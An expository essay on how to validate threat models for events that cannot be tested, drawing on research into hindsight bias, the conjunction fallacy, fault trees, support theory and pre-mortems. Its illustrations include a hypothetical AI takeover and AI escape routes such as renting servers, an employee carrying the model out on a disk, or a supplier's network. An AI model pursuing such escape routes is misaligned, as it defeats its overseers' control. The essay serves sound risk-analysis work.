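# How to validate threat models for events that cannot be tested in advance

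## What a threat model claims and why it cannot be tested whole

A threat model is an account of who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. Security teams write threat models for computer networks, and reactor engineers and military planners produce much the same thing under other names. We can check models of ordinary harms against what later happens, as an insurer does when it compares a flood risk model with flood records. There are no such records for a catastrophe that has never happened. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper that grew out of an expert workshop, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain that nobody can show a risk model to be valid without comparing it with outcomes, yet the model is built to prevent those outcomes.

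A takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) is a hard case because nobody can stage one as a trial. In such a takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against people's will. According to LessWrong, a forum where people discuss such risks, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah holds that a threat model for AI ideally combines a development model of how people come to build artificial general intelligence with a risk model of how that intelligence leads to existential catastrophe.

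Some parts of such a model are easier to test than others. The physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-science" for questions that people can ask of science but that science cannot answer. A letter in reply, *Science and Trans-Science*, called for separating questions science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. A takeover threat model contains both kinds. No trial will show whether the whole sequence would run to its end, but often a test could show whether an AI system can carry out a particular step, and nobody has run it yet. Partial validation means testing single steps or assumptions when the whole cannot be tested.

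### Scenarios, obstacles and two opposite errors

A scenario describes one course of events and is more specific than the threat model it illustrates, so the threat model may still be correct when the scenario is wrong. Suppose a scenario has an AI system copying itself onto rented servers in March 2028. If that doesn't happen, the scenario was wrong, but it may still be true that an AI system could escape by renting servers, which is the threat model's claim.

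An obstacle is anything that would stop or delay a step, such as a shortage, a defender's response or a missing skill. Validation means gathering evidence on whether a model is accurate enough for the decision it informs.

A threat model can leave out a real obstacle to the harm or a real path to it. An omitted obstacle makes the harm look more likely than it is. For example, the author may describe an AI system building a factory but never ask who would sell it the machines. An omitted path makes the harm look less likely than it is, as when an author who thinks only about escapes over the internet forgets that an employee could carry the system out on a disk.

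Jackson and colleagues worry mainly about omitted paths. They argue that a model covering only a fraction of the possible scenarios will tend to underestimate total risk, so many current methods may give a lower bound. But if a model also omits obstacles on the paths it includes, it can overestimate the risk from those paths, and its estimate is then neither a lower nor an upper bound.

### The arithmetic of steps and routes

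Suppose a harm needs ten steps, and each succeeds 80% of the time given that all the earlier ones have succeeded. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%, so the harm is unlikely even though each step is likely. Now suppose the threat model omits an eleventh step, at which an attacker succeeds a quarter of the time after completing the first ten. The true figure is 0.11 × 0.25, or just under 3%, so the omission made the harm look four times as likely as it is.

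Omitting paths can cause an equally large error in the other direction. If five independent routes lead to the harm and each has an 11% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is one minus the chance that all five fail, which is 1 − 0.89⁵, or about 44% (43% using the unrounded 10.7%). An author who described only one route would also underestimate the risk by a factor of four.

The two errors, missing routes and missing hurdles, can cancel out. Suppose a model describes only one of five routes and also omits a hurdle common to all five, which an attacker clears a quarter of the time. The true chance is then a quarter of 43%, or about 11%, which matches the single-route model's estimate even though the reasoning behind it is mostly wrong. Anyone who used that model to choose a safeguard would protect only one of the five routes.

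All of this depends on how far the steps, or the routes, succeed and fail together. The 80% figures above are conditional on earlier success, so any correlation between steps is already inside them and the multiplication is exact. People often estimate differently, looking at each step by itself, and then multiplying is right only if the steps are independent. The possible range is wide:

| | Independent | Succeed or fail together | As opposed as possible |
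|---|---|---|---|
| All ten steps succeed (80% each, taken alone) | 11% | 80% | 0% |
| At least one of five routes works (11% each) | 44% | 11% | 55% |

Positive correlation raises the chance that an attacker completes a long chain of steps and lowers the chance that at least one route works. Even imperfect correlation matters. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to be highly able, with a 95% chance of passing each step, or middling, with a 65% chance. The average at each step is still 80%, but the chance of completing all ten is now 31%. This is because an attacker who has passed nine steps is almost certainly the able one and will pass the tenth about 94% of the time.

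Jackson and colleagues think AI capabilities tend to move together. For example, a system that is useful for writing malware is probably also useful for evading detection. Most current risk models still assume independence. Without that assumption, a model with ten parameters requires estimates of forty-five pairwise correlations. People who argue about AI takeover disagree over whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps at all. For routes, the most common source of correlation is probably a shared defence. If one monitoring system covers all five routes and it works, all five fail together.

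### Why evidence can confirm such a model only in part

A model of a complicated part of the world cannot be proved true, even with plenty of data. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) made this argument about models of groundwater and buried nuclear waste in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, and added that it no doubt applied to many biological, economic and artificial intelligence models. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as a piece of mathematics, where every component is known and independently established. Models of nature are open because they rest on incomplete measurements and on background assumptions that nobody can list in full.

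Their example is a woman who says that if it rains tomorrow, she will stay at home and work on her paper. It rains, but she goes out because her mother has died. Her statement was incomplete rather than false, because it left out the circumstances that would override it. Suppose instead that she is at home working, and an observer concludes that it must be raining. The observer has committed the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Anyone who declares a model true because its prediction was correct makes the same mistake.

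When a threat model's prediction fails, it is often unclear whether the central idea or a side assumption was wrong. A successful prediction is also hard to interpret, because other models might have predicted the same thing, and errors in the side assumptions may cancel out unnoticed, as they did in the example of the five doors. Observations that agree with a model can therefore only make its central idea more probable, and the more numerous and varied they are, the more probable it becomes.

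Hydrologists have some figures on how often a model's underlying picture of a system is wrong. Oreskes and colleagues cite a review of five groundwater models that researchers checked against observations years later. None had predicted accurately, typically because the underlying picture was wrong or because conditions changed in ways the modellers had not foreseen. Bredehoeft (2005), in *The conceptualization model problem*, estimated that new data overturned the prevailing picture in 20–30% of analyses. His data were limited, and five models is a very small sample. Still, these were professionals studying physical systems, and people modelling adversaries, who can adapt to defences, are unlikely to do better.

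Some in that field would abandon the vocabulary. Konikow and Bredehoeft (1992), in *Ground-water models cannot be validated*, called validation futile and the word misleading. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found contradictory claims in the literature that validation is essential, possible, impossible, or achievable only in the negative sense of showing a model wrong. Much of the disagreement is about how much "validated" should mean. Oreskes and colleagues objected to official definitions under which a validated model reflects how the real world behaves. A weaker definition, "accurate enough for the decision it serves", avoids most of their criticism, though they point out that someone has to decide what counts as enough. A model that is off by a factor of five might still be good for choosing between two safeguards but useless for setting a legal limit on risk.

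### Judging by hindsight

Since nobody can test these models whole, much of the evidence about the methods behind them comes from history. A later reader who already knows what happened compares it with an earlier scenario or exercise.

Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975) reports the classic experiment on how knowing an outcome affects judgment. Students in Israel read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible endings. One group was told no ending, while the others were told that one of the four had occurred, though not always the real one. In one run, students told no ending gave a British victory 34% on average, and those told the British had won gave it 57%. In all 24 such comparisons, students gave an ending a higher average probability when told it had occurred. The average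 increase was 10.8 percentage points, which roughly doubled the ending's odds. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. Students who believed the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution after sharp reverses, while those who believed the British had lost thought it rather irrelevant. In a further experiment, students tried to answer as if they did not know the ending, and overestimated what they would have known.

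This is hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight bias*, counted more than 800 papers on it, in settings from medical diagnosis to terrorist attacks. Replications of Fischhoff's design have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, with a pooled effect of 0.12. The bias is well documented, but we can't say how much it inflates a given reader's opinion of a given forecast.

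Fischhoff also points out that no one can disprove an estimate of zero, 7% or 98.6% for the chance of a nuclear war during the 1960s. The war did not happen, which refutes only an estimate of 100%.

People nonetheless judge decisions by how they turned out, even when they know the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a physician who goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. This outcome bias is distinct from hindsight bias, because participants were told the 8% risk and did not have to estimate it. The study had only 20 participants, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated it with 692 and found a larger effect, even among people who said that outcomes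 should not count. Baron and Hershey allow that outcomes are fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew, or when there is a run of similar decisions to learn from, which a single catastrophe or escape does not provide.

Methods of foresight can also look better than they are because of which stories survive. An organisation can talk for decades about a crisis it foresaw, but will mostly keep quiet about preparing for one that never came. Fischhoff quotes the same kind of complaint about history from R. H. Tawney, who said historians make the existing order look inevitable by emphasising the forces that won and playing down the ones that lost. Jackson and colleagues report a similar worry about AI incident data, that developers publicise the favourable cases and leave out the failures.

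### Warnings that undo themselves

If people believe a warning and act on it, the harm may not happen, and the result looks just like a false alarm. The year-2000 computer problem is a well-documented case. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900, and in the late 1990s many people predicted failures on 1 January 2000. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and very little went wrong.

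In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated that the United States had spent about $100 billion on the problem and judged the spending necessary. The committee called the mild results abroad "somewhat surprising" and conceded that the full extent of the failures would probably never be known, since companies and countries had no incentive to report them. The economist John Quiggin argued instead, in *The Y2K scare* (2005), that most of the money was wasted, because places that prepared little did about as well. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and repairs there covered only critical systems. Many small businesses elsewhere did nothing.

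Defenders of the repairs dispute the comparison. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* objected that the £1.6 million often quoted as Italian government spending was only the cost of running its coordinating effort. Barton reported in the New Zealand Herald that Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's readiness commission, answered a similar argument based on Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam by saying that those economies depended far less on technology. Quiggin finds it absurd to say this of Italy, and notes that countries with older computers should have fared worse.

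Nobody can rerun that night without the repairs. Evidence from before the date is more useful than the argument over it. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would come during 1999, when many organisations entered their 2000 financial year. That made the warning falsifiable, meaning that it ruled out something people could actually observe, and it supplied an indicator, an observation named in advance that should appear if a threat model is right. Quiggin reports that no critical system failed in 1999. (Repairs were well under way by then, so the test was not a clean one. Surveys also found that over 70% of companies had already met glitches, mostly without the public noticing, which suggests that the bug was real and usually easy to fix.)

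The other evidence concerns chips embedded in machinery such as lifts. Forecasts from late 1998 and early 1999 put their failure rate at 2–3%. By the last quarter of 1999, analysis of test results pointed to 0.001%, according to the Senate committee. That part of the threat model was too high by a factor of two to three thousand, and engineers could find this out before 2000 began.

### What counts as a catch

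Given all these ways of fooling oneself, a claim that some method "caught" a danger or an obstacle has to answer five questions.

1. Did someone write it down before the event? Recollection will not do, since people who know the ending overestimate what they would have known without it.
2. Was it specific? "Computers may fail" fits almost any year. "Programs that store two-digit years will misread dates after 31 December 1999" could have turned out false.
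3. Did the authors give it weight? A danger in the main findings, with a probability attached, is worth more than the same danger in an annex with sixty others.
4. Did anyone act on it? If nobody did, the method may have seen the danger but it changed nothing. If people did act, a quiet outcome is ambiguous, and one has to look for places where nobody acted, as Quiggin did with Italy.
5. How many false alarms stood beside it? In *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff credits Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander for missing signals that had been buried in noise. The year-2000 warnings had noise of their own: forecasters also expected computer failures on 1 January and 9 September 1999, and both days passed without incident.

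## Experiments on how detail and omissions change judged risk

A written scenario can mislead people, including its writer, about how likely an event is. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this by giving different people different descriptions of the same risk and comparing their estimates. They have found that adding a plausible cause can make a story seem more likely, although an added detail can never raise its probability. They have also found that when a list leaves out some causes, most readers barely allow for the missing ones.

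### The forecasters and the invasion of Poland

The chance that two things both happen cannot be greater than the chance of either one alone. This is the conjunction rule, and people who break it commit the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982 followed the rule. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in 1983. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

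The forecasters' average estimate was 0.14% for the break in relations alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion plus the break. (These are geometric means, which suit answers that differ by factors of ten or more.) The forecasters also judged a 30% fall in American oil consumption more likely when the question mentioned a dramatic rise in oil prices (0.36%) than when it didn't (0.22%). Among 245 students, the estimate was 3.1% for a Californian earthquake causing a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people and 2.2% for a flood that deadly anywhere in North America, from any cause.

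Much of the effect seems to come from the causal link. In another problem, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. Tversky and Kahneman then removed the link by asking about the age of a second, unrelated man, and the error rate fell to 29%. They also found that adding a motive tends to make a crime seem more likely when the motive is plausible but wouldn't have occurred to the reader, which is the kind of detail good scenario writers look for.

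The Poland figures can't both be right, but we can't tell from them which one was wrong. The scenario may have led its readers to estimate too high a probability. Or the other group's estimate may have been too low because they hadn't thought of Poland, in which case the scenario supplied a path they had omitted. Neither event happened in 1983, but that doesn't refute either estimate.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities. One reason is that a plan succeeds through a series of steps that each look likely, but can fail in many ways that each look unlikely. A scenario therefore makes success easier to believe, even when failure is equally probable. An AI takeover scenario usually describes a plan that succeeds, so readers have to think of most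 of the possible failures themselves.

### How much depends on the wording

In the best-known version of the experiment, Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had taken part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. One objection is that readers may take "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. But this reading can't explain the Poland result. As *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on an internet forum, points out, each forecaster saw only one statement, so none had a reason to read the short one as "a break but no invasion".

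Evidence from doctors also counts against the objection. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms by likelihood. On average, 91% ranked the combination of a rare symptom and a common one as more likely than the rare symptom. Afterwards, 60 of the 62 physicians they questioned said they had not assumed that a listed symptom was the patient's only one.

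The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) criticized this research more broadly. He disputed the list of biases that Kahneman, Tversky and others had compiled, and argued that many of them disappear when the question is about frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman had found a large effect of this kind in 1983. When they asked students for percentages of the men in a health survey, 65% gave a higher figure for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had one. When they asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% of students made this error, and only 11% did when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. One possible reason is that "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, including "plausible", whereas "how many" has only one.

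Asking about frequencies doesn't always prevent errors. Students estimated that four pages of a novel would contain about 13 seven-letter words ending in "ing", while others estimated that the same pages would contain about 5 seven-letter words with "n" as the sixth letter. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter, so the second estimate should have been at least as high as the first. According to Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the two sides largely agree about what frequency wording does but disagree about whether a single event can have a probability, which Gigerenzer denies.

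An unprecedented catastrophe such as a takeover has no past cases to count. A forecaster can imagine 100 possible futures and ask in how many of them a takeover happens, but these are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey. The exercise is probably still worth doing, since it takes almost no effort. The error rates are weak evidence of how often people make the error in everyday forecasting. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to bring out the error, and they say that the results are not an unbiased estimate of how common it is.

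### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes, then into the causes of those. Engineers use fault trees to estimate the chance of failures such as reactor accidents. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012), in *Fault Trees Sensitivity of estimated failure probabilities to problem representation*, a reprint of their 1978 paper, used a tree for a car that will not start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of 100 failures to start would belong under each branch.

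Some people saw the whole tree. Others saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Leaving out a branch doesn't make its problems less common, so people with the shorter tree should have moved those cases to "all other problems". Students with the full tree put 8 cases in 100 under that heading and 39 under the three branches missing from the other version. Students with the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there. They assigned 86 cases to the three specific branches they could still see, compared with 53 for students with the full tree. When a different version left out the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, students should have put 61 cases under "all other problems" but put only 23 there.

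Experienced mechanics did better, but their estimate for "all other problems" was still about half what it should have been, though they would surely have recognised the missing causes if someone had named them.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for the same shortfall. The first is availability, meaning that causes people can't see don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity, since the boundaries between branches are vague and somebody might count a corroded starter cable as a battery problem. The third is credibility, because people may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. To distinguish these explanations, they varied how credible the tree's cover story was and had people think up causes separately.

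The explanations have different consequences for threat models. If people only put missing causes under a neighbouring branch, the total risk could still be right. Misplaced trust in the list is mainly a problem for readers, since the author knows how carefully it was made. But if causes don't come to mind, authors will miss them too, and an "other" category will be too small.

A study of doctors supports the last explanation. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 22-year-old woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen to 59 hospital doctors. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The rest were given the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. Doctors with the short list gave "none of the above" 50% on average, while those with the long list gave the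 three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. Doctors gave gastroenteritis 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one. Vagueness in the categories is unlikely to explain this, because doctors don't think of appendicitis as a kind of gastroenteritis.

Listing more possibilities can also change decisions. Redelmeier and colleagues described another patient, with fever and a headache, to 148 final-year medical students. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of students when the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, and by 32% when it also mentioned four more serious possibilities.

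### Support theory

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more weight when it appeared as two separate branches. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general account of such effects. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has some amount of support, s(A), which is roughly how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that A is true rather than its alternative B is

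P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Unpacking an event means replacing its general description with a list of cases. If A consists of two separate cases, A₁ and A₂, the theory assumes that

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Unpacking A therefore tends to raise its judged probability. Unpacking B makes the denominator larger and lowers the judged probability of A. According to Redelmeier and colleagues, the list has more support than the general description because it reminds people of cases they had overlooked and makes the cases they already knew about more vivid. They compare this to a coastline, which gets longer when you measure it on a more detailed map.

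One study asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. Exactly one of these outcomes must occur, so the chances should total 100%, but the averages total 164%. All four averages were also higher than the rates in the medical literature, so in this case, unusually, we know that the error was overestimation.

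When there are only two possible outcomes, the formula requires the answers to add up to 100%. Medical students who judged the same man's chance of surviving his hospital stay gave 78%, and others who judged his chance of dying gave 21%, for a total of 99%. But *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the totals for pairs of complementary outcomes were sometimes above 100% and sometimes below it. The exact formula is therefore doubtful, though the effect of unpacking does not depend on it.

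### Search planners and a lost hunter

Most of these experiments used students, or doctors considering one patient. *Cognition in the woods* (Hill, 2012) studied people whose work is closer to threat modelling. When someone gets lost in the wilderness, planners mark out a search area, divide it into segments and estimate the probability that the person is in each segment or in the "rest of the world", everywhere outside the area. Hill reports that the most common reason searches take too long is that the person has left the area and the planners were slow to extend it.

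In one experiment, 32 trained search planners received a map and an invented case of a missing deer hunter, and estimated the chance that he was outside the search area. Half of them then considered five segments inside the area, one at a time, while the other half considered five ways the hunter could have left it. When they estimated again, the chance that he was outside fell from 16% to 14% in the first group and rose from 19% to 22% in the second. The shifts were small, and only 11 of the 32 planners showed the effect. Experience didn't seem to protect them, since 8 of the 16 more experienced planners showed the effect, compared with 3 of the 16 others, although that difference was not statistically significant.

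The separate estimates were much less accurate. The planners who began by giving the hunter a 19% chance of being outside the search area gave the five exits probabilities that added up to 72% on average. Those who considered the segments gave probabilities that added up to 107% for the search area alone. Planners who reconsidered the overall chance after seeing the list changed it only a little, but a planner who added up the separate estimates would have made a large error. People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe by listing the routes to it and summing their probabilities are also adding up separate estimates.

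Hill interviewed the planners one at a time at a conference booth, whereas real planning teams discuss a case and average their estimates. The hunter was fictional, so there was no correct answer, and nobody can tell whether either group's second estimate was better than its first. Most of this research has similar limits. Participants typically spent a few minutes alone on a hypothetical question and got no feedback, while a team may work on a threat model for months and show it to critics.

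Higher stakes may not improve these judgments much. Tversky and Kahneman let 125 students bet on sequences of die rolls for a real $25 prize. One sequence was the same as another option but with an extra roll at the start, so it could win only if the shorter one also won. Even so, 65% of these students chose the longer sequence, compared with 62% of a group playing without a prize. There is less evidence on whether expert teams do better, although the political psychologist Philip Tetlock later ran scenario experiments with specialists.

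None of these experiments included an adversary either. With an adversary, writing the list may change the risk as well as people's estimate of it, because a defender who reads a list of routes can block some of them, and an attacker who reads a list of obstacles can prepare for them.

### The same risk described in four ways

Suppose a reader estimates the chance that an AI system copies itself out of its developer's computers within a year. With no details, the reader's support is 1 for "it escapes" and 4 for "it does not", so the judged chance is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. These numbers are invented, and only their ratio matters.

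Suppose two authors now add detail, and each doubles the support for a different outcome. The first lists ways the system could escape: it rents servers, an employee carries it out on a disk, or it gets out through a supplier's network. This doubles the support for escape. The second lists obstacles, each described as the first thing to stop an attempt: monitoring software raises an alarm, the system has no money for servers, or the files are too large to move unnoticed. This doubles the support for "it does not".

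| What the description lists | Support for escape | Support for no escape | Judged chance of escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Routes | 2 | 4 | 33% |
| Obstacles | 1 | 8 | 11% |
| Both | 2 | 8 | 20% |

The reader's estimate is three times as high in the second row as in the third, although the AI system and its safeguards are the same throughout. If the true chance is 20%, the list of routes made the estimate too high and the list of obstacles made it too low. But if the reader had never thought of employees with disks, 33% may be closer to the truth. The estimate returns to 20% in the last row only because each list happened to double the support for its side. A longer or more vivid list would have shifted the estimate toward the side it supports.

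Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at the same level of detail and to unpack the alternatives to whatever diagnosis they favour. For a takeover scenario, this would mean describing the ways it could fail as fully as the way it succeeds. Hill similarly suggests that search planners first list the ways the lost person could have left the area. But he warns that searchers often walk past a victim the first time, and planners who have just thought of five ways out may give up on the right area too soon. As a compromise, he proposes that half the planners list the ways out while the other half divide up the search area as usual, though he wants more research before anyone adopts this.

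## Experiments on pre-mortems

The pre-mortem is a popular exercise for thinking of ways a plan could fail. A team assumes that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Experiments fairly consistently show that this makes people less confident in a plan. There is much less evidence that the reasons they write down are the right ones.

### The procedure

The psychologist Gary Klein developed the method with colleagues. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes a typical session:

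1. The team hears a briefing on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everyone works alone, writing down every reason they can think of, especially reasons they would normally keep to themselves for fear of seeming impolitic.
4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until all the reasons are on record.
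5. Afterwards the project manager goes through the list, looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In a pre-mortem, people assume the plan has failed and say what did go wrong, whereas in an ordinary critique they say what might go wrong. Klein thinks this makes it safer for people with doubts to speak up. He describes a pre-mortem on software for military air-campaign planners. One team member, who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting, said that an algorithm would take hours to run on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

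In Klein's example, people in the room already knew about the problem and the solution, and the exercise got them to say so. That is valuable, but a threat model for an unprecedented event may omit an obstacle that nobody in the room has thought of, and the example is no evidence that a pre-mortem would find it.

### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein cites one paper, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). He says that people who imagine an outcome has already happened are 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons" for it. Others have repeated the claim with slight changes. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) drops the word "correctly". *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*, a 2017 paper by EFCOG, a group of contractors at US Department of Energy sites, gives the gain as "up to 30%" and applies it to identifying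 risks.

The 1989 experiments varied whether an event was in the past or the future, and whether it was certain or possible. Collins writes in *The premortem* that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but did not assess their quality, so the 1989 paper doesn't support the claim that imagining an event as certain helps people identify its causes correctly.

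Suppose someone who would normally list ten reasons for a failure, four of them correct, lists thirteen in a pre-mortem. If the three extra reasons are all wrong, the person has still found only four real causes, and the share of correct reasons has fallen from 40% to 31%. If all three are correct, the person has found seven. In both cases, the experimenters would have recorded a 30% gain in the number of reasons.

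More specific reasons wouldn't settle the question either. They are easier to check, but the added detail may only make them sound more convincing, as in the example of the invasion of Poland.

A longer list can still help an author who is worried about omissions, since reading a few bad suggestions takes little effort. Using the list to estimate probabilities is riskier, because an imaginary obstacle can lower the estimate just as a real one can.

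### Effects on confidence and performance

There is little research on whether pre-mortems work. In *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure*, Koellinger and Treffers (2015) could find no empirical evidence that they work as a remedy for overconfidence, but Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had already tested them. They had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu, under five conditions. According to Collins's summary, students who imagined that the plan had failed (the pre-mortem group) lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

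Nobody knew how good the lockdown plan was, so it is unclear whether the students were right to lose confidence in it or whether the exercise misled them. It is also unclear whether they were right to regain confidence, since nobody tried out the solutions.

In *Premortem*, a 2020 poster, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott tested whether imagining success has the same effect as imagining failure. They gave 53 students a plan for a university security breach, in which everyone had five days to change their email password or lose access to the network. Some students imagined that the plan had completely failed (a pre-mortem), some imagined that it had completely succeeded, and the rest did a filler task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two, by 0.81 standard deviations, which is large for this kind of study. A second experiment with 43 students found no significant difference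 in confidence between individuals and groups doing pre-mortems, though a sample that small could easily miss one.

*Premortem light* (2016) measured how well people carried out their plans. At Michigan Tech, 48 officer cadets worked in small teams on six unfamiliar field challenges. (A later account of what appears to be the same experiment gives 52 cadets.) Each team used a shortened pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, fixated less while solving problems, and made significantly fewer errors, without taking longer overall. The drop in errors is better evidence than a change in confidence, because errors on a course can be observed. But the cadets got their results within minutes, and no opponent was trying to make them fail.

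Two further experiments at the same university compared the pre-mortem with asking people for the worst-case scenario. In one, 72 people judged an engineering plan, and the number of reasons they gave did not differ significantly between the two prompts. In the other, 82 participants gave more reasons with the pre-mortem. In both experiments, people gave different kinds of reasons in response to the two prompts, so an author looking for omissions might find more by using both than by spending longer on either one.

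### Blaming causes outside one's control

The largest trial, *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021), found a side effect that matters more for threat models than any change in confidence. It included three pre-registered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 participants in total. Participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set a health goal, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. The comparison groups imagined that they had done well, imagined an outcome that was not described as good or bad, or did no exercise.

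The pre-mortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who did it were more likely to blame things they couldn't control, such as the weather or bad luck, instead of their own skill or effort. Participants also had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. The researchers found no difference between the groups in whether people took that chance.

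These participants worked alone, online, on small personal matters. In Klein's version, colleagues in the room can point out each other's mistakes, which might correct the bias. Working as a group might also make the bias worse, if the team finds it more comfortable to blame somebody who isn't there.

If the bias does carry over, it would distort a threat model predictably. Suppose a security team imagines that an intruder has stolen its files. The team may write that a supplier was hacked or that the intruder found an unknown flaw, without mentioning that nobody reads the alarms at weekends. Everything on the list could be true, but the list would omit the weakness the team could most easily fix.

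An author who imagines that the attack in their own threat model has failed is similarly tempted to blame bad luck or a new law rather than admit that the fourth step would never have worked. Bad luck is only a weak objection to the threat model, because an unlucky attacker can often try again, whereas a step that can't work refutes the model unless the attacker can get around it. The bias would fill the list with the weaker kind of obstacle. A session leader could ask for a fixed number of causes of each kind, but that remedy would also need to be tested.

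### Whether the listed causes were real

These results don't show whether the causes people listed were the ones that later caused trouble. The closest check is an experiment in Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, which compared the pre-mortem with brainstorming. Collins gives the following details from the published version. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned to teams of four to six. Every team got the same plan, which was to add a fuse that detonates near the target to a torpedo that previously had to hit it. They had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

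The plan was based on a real project that had run into serious risks its planners had missed. A panel of senior faculty, who didn't know which method each team had used, looked for those risks in the teams' lists. The pre-mortem teams had identified more of these risks than the other teams. They also listed more risks that the panel rated as creative and plausible, and proposed more effective changes to the plan.

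This is the best evidence that a pre-mortem can find real omissions, but it all comes from one project. Teams of that size could have numbered only 17 to 25, so each method had perhaps a dozen. The scoring Collins describes also did not penalize teams for listing risks that never arose, so we can learn about hits from the result but very little about false alarms.

EFCOG collected the results of 39 pre-mortems on real projects, held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. Participants identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. In projects that later compiled a formal risk register, 313 of the 425 registered risks (74%) came from the pre-mortem. Staff found the other 26% in later reviews, when they went through the project activity by activity. The mix of serious and minor risks was much the same in both groups.

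So the pre-mortems missed at least a quarter of the risks the teams eventually registered, including some of the serious ones. The 74% probably also overstates how well the method works, because the pre-mortem came first and got credit for any risk that both methods would have found. EFCOG compared the lists only with later reviews, not with what went wrong on the projects, although records like these could allow that comparison.

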